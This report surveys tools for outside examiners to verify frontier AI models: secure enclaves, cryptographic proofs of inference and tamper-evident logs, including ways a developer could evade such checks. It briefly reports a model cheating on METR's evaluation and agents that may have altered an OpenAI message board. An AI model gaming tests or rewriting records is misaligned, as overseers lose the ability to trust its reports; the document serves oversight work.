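A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor can also issue a remote attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to test a model without showing each other their secrets:

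1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate so that outsiders can recognise the signature.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before running it.
3. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, which shows that the statement is new.
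4. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can work these out by rebuilding the software from public source code, provided that the same code always gives the same result, which Huawei could not manage with its equipment.
5. If the hashes match, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both over encrypted connections.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the evaluator the overall results. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

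The code for running the model or scoring the answers may also contain secrets. Each side can hide parts of its code, and the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with private data, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the test.

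The first pilots with real confidential material took place in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders run double-blind tests on a Gemini Flash-Lite model. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content in the local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

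*Double Blind Evals* puts the extra computing at less than 5%, but takes this figure from a 2023 paper, not from measurements in the pilots. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was lightweight and about a year old, and the test used machines with one H100 graphics processor each. The largest models run on many processors at once, and the report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between processors might leak secrets about the model. The 2026 pilots did not settle whether it does.

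Enclaves without a graphics processor are much slower. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave that had only ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor outside an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about twice as much as similar processors outside an enclave and 48 times as much as the graphics processor. On a broad knowledge test, the model in the enclave scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The compression probably caused much of that gap, which an examiner might mistake for a weakness of the model.

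But their design goes further than the pilots because it also covers the model that customers use. The first enclave publishes the test result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions in a public log. A second enclave serves customers and starts only if its model has the same hash. Each customer gets a signed record linking the reply to the tested model and its score. The developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves for this to work. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips.

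With an enclave, the examiner depends less on the developer for observation. The developer cannot read the questions, change the answers or swap the model halfway through. The Commission would have much less to verify than if it ordered the developer to switch off logging.

These checks still depend on what the developer chooses to supply. If the developer loads a weaker checkpoint, the chip will correctly sign that checkpoint's hash. If the examiner asks for transcripts of past incidents and the developer leaves out half of them, an enclave can show only that the analysis ran correctly on the half it received. An attestation also cannot show that the examiner tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, because a test with a poor harness would still produce a properly signed low score.

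### One device that both sides must trust

An enclave's security depends on its chip. Trask and colleagues say that the owner of the machines and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break into the enclave, assuming the manufacturer keeps its keys safe and the software has no serious flaws. In the 2026 pilots, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the model's developer also owned the machines. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the hardware to keep out a company that had physical control of it.

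Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware. Some attacks infer secrets indirectly, for example from timing, and others interfere with the processor or mislead it about how its memory is laid out. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with updates. An examiner can refuse any chip whose attestation shows an outdated version, but this does not protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

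Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sometimes relies on instruments that a plant's operator supplies or shares. Its inspectors then have to authenticate the instrument, i.e. establish that its readings are genuine. They can test it with a radioactive source of known strength and put tamper-evident seals on its case. They can also add a digital signature to the data close to the sensor, because a signature added in the control room would not reveal earlier changes.

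The problem is harder when the readings are secret. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to check material from nuclear weapons. Their prototypes used an "information barrier", which kept the detailed measurements inside the device and showed inspectors only whether the material met agreed criteria. The host country had to be sure that the device leaked nothing, and inspectors needed to be able to trust a passing result. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

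Arms control specialists have proposed random selection to satisfy both the host and the inspectors. For example, the host might supply ten supposedly identical devices, from which the inspectors pick one at random to use and five others to take apart. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a one in ten chance of using it. Rigging more devices does not help, because the inspectors become more likely to open one and discover the fraud. The host keeps its secrets because the devices that leave the site have never measured anything.

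An examiner of AI models could copy some of these methods. It could choose at random which of the developer's servers to use, and it could run a public model in the enclave and compare the answers with those from its own copy, much as inspectors check equipment against a known radioactive source. Taking a device apart would reveal far less, since few regulators could find a hidden flaw among the billions of transistors in a modern processor.

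Another option is to repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that people could then choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust, but that a single broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the questions. Using more manufacturers therefore makes the result more reliable but also makes a leak more likely. Developers would probably object to repeating the test this way on their most valuable models.

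### Proofs that a model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights, and the checker does not have to trust the hardware. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

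A × (B × r) = C × r

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, calculating A × B in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while this test takes about 300 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p of about 2 billion, the test misses an error in C with probability at most 1/p.

In a cryptographic proof of a model run, the developer commits to the weights and the run's intermediate results, then answers random questions that test whether they are consistent. It derives the questions by hashing its commitments, so it cannot choose easy ones. Further steps hide the weights from the checker.

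These proofs have become much faster. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, needed more than six minutes to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model that Anthropic used for FlashProve. The table compares zkLLM and FlashProve with Sable, which Solberg presented in November in *Sable* (2026).

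| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token |
| Length of request | One run | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds on average, when proving many requests together |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
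| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The hardware and the length of the requests differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

Proving still takes a lot of computation. FlashProve used between 72 and 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software needed to process the same text. But a regulator would need proofs of only a sample of replies. If a developer sent 5% of requests to a different model, asking for proofs of 59 randomly chosen replies would give the regulator a 95% chance of detecting it. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce those proofs in about nine minutes. The regulator would have to choose the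 replies after the model had answered, because otherwise the developer could use the right model for those requests only.

A more serious problem is that ordinary AI services do not use the arithmetic that these systems prove. They use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. FlashProve and Sable use whole numbers, which always give the same result. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary software with the tokens FlashProve's version chose. None matched at every token, according to Ticong, so a strict check would have rejected all of these honest replies.

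A developer could serve customers the whole-number version if it accepted the loss in quality, or the regulator could accept a looser match, but then a similar model might pass. FlashProve-Next, which is by an independent researcher despite its name, tries to prove ordinary floating-point runs by checking random parts of the calculation and allowing for rounding. With its default settings, a developer could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would require 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

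FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, including the request. Sable has proved runs of 16,384 tokens, but these are still far too short for most tests of agents. AI agents in the Hugging Face attack produced some transcripts that were millions of tokens long.

Proofs give an examiner strong evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer. They can therefore catch changes that statistical identity tests can miss, such as when a company alters a model slightly or only some of the time. Anthropic suggests that evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one on offer, and that regulators could use it to enforce rules on approved models. But a proof covers the filters around the model only if someone builds them into the proof, and it cannot show why the model gave a bad answer.

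### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

After an incident, an examiner needs to know whether the records it receives are the originals. A developer can make a log tamper-evident by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who changes an old entry must also change every later hash. If the examiner already holds a recent hash, it can recalculate the chain and discover the change.

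The developer could, for example, send an examiner the latest hash every hour. A hash is only 32 bytes and in practice reveals nothing about the content, so the developer would not have to share secrets until there was something to investigate. Web browsers already rely on public logs built on similar principles to help catch wrongly issued security certificates. The public log in *Attestable Audits* would record test results in a similar way, making it harder for a developer to withdraw a bad score.

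The investigators at OpenAI could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. If someone outside the company had held hourly hashes from the previous two weeks, the investigators could have detected any change to messages already in the log. Copies on storage that the agents could not reach would also have let the investigators recover the original text.

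A tamper-evident log removes the need to trust whoever stores the records, but not whoever creates them. Whoever controls the logging software can write a false entry, which the log will then preserve. Numbering every run in advance would reveal a missing run, if no run could start without a number. A team could still run a test on a machine outside the system without leaving a trace in the log.

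Storing complete transcripts under the examiner's control also creates a security risk, because they may contain dangerous information and trade secrets. Encrypting them could reduce that risk if the developer and the examiner each held part of the key.

### Sealed questions and the examiner's own harness

An examiner can also reduce its dependence on the developer by bringing its own questions and software. The questions lose their value if the developer trains a model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that existing arrangements did too little to protect evaluators' secrets.

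Sealing the questions in an enclave lets the examiner reuse them for the next model, but it also prevents anyone else from noticing badly written ones. The examiner could publish a hash of the questions before the test. If the developer later disputed the result, an independent expert could read the questions and use the hash to confirm that the examiner had not changed them.

Double-blind tests also make elicitation harder. An evaluator may have to write its software using a fake version of the model, and may receive only overall scores from the real one. METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half after its staff read transcripts and saw that the model had cheated. An evaluator who received only overall scores would have reported the higher figure. The two sides could agree to give the evaluator the transcripts, but this would reveal more about the model.

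The harness is another difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's scores depended heavily on whether ARC Prize used its own harness or OpenAI's memory features. An examiner could run both in an enclave, but OpenAI might want to hide parts of its code, which would make it harder to work out why the scores differed. Enclaves also restrict outgoing messages, so they are poorly suited to testing an agent that needs the internet. A simulated internet inside the enclave might work, but it would be somewhat less realistic.

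### Who installs and maintains the checks

Most of these tools would still depend on the developer's engineers to load the weights, connect the logs to every system that runs models, and keep the service working inside enclaves. Each update to the software in an enclave changes its hashes, so the examiner has to review the new version before trusting it. A frequently updated product could need a review every few weeks.

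Honest mistakes could also cause the check to fail. If an engineer installed a security fix without telling the examiner, the attestation would no longer match, just as it would if the developer had installed something to spy on the test. An examiner that saw many harmless mismatches might stop investigating them properly, as METR's staff did with spurious error messages before the theft of its credits.

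None of this software is ready for routine use by a regulator. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve's code as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. The team used a formal tool to prove that the protocol is sound, but Help Net Security says the proof does not guarantee that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running program match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

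A regulator could have an independent contractor install and maintain the checks, but the contractor would need deep access to some of the developer's most sensitive machines. Enclaves for individual tests would be easier to start with, because the examiner can rent and launch one itself and the developer only has to supply the model. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.
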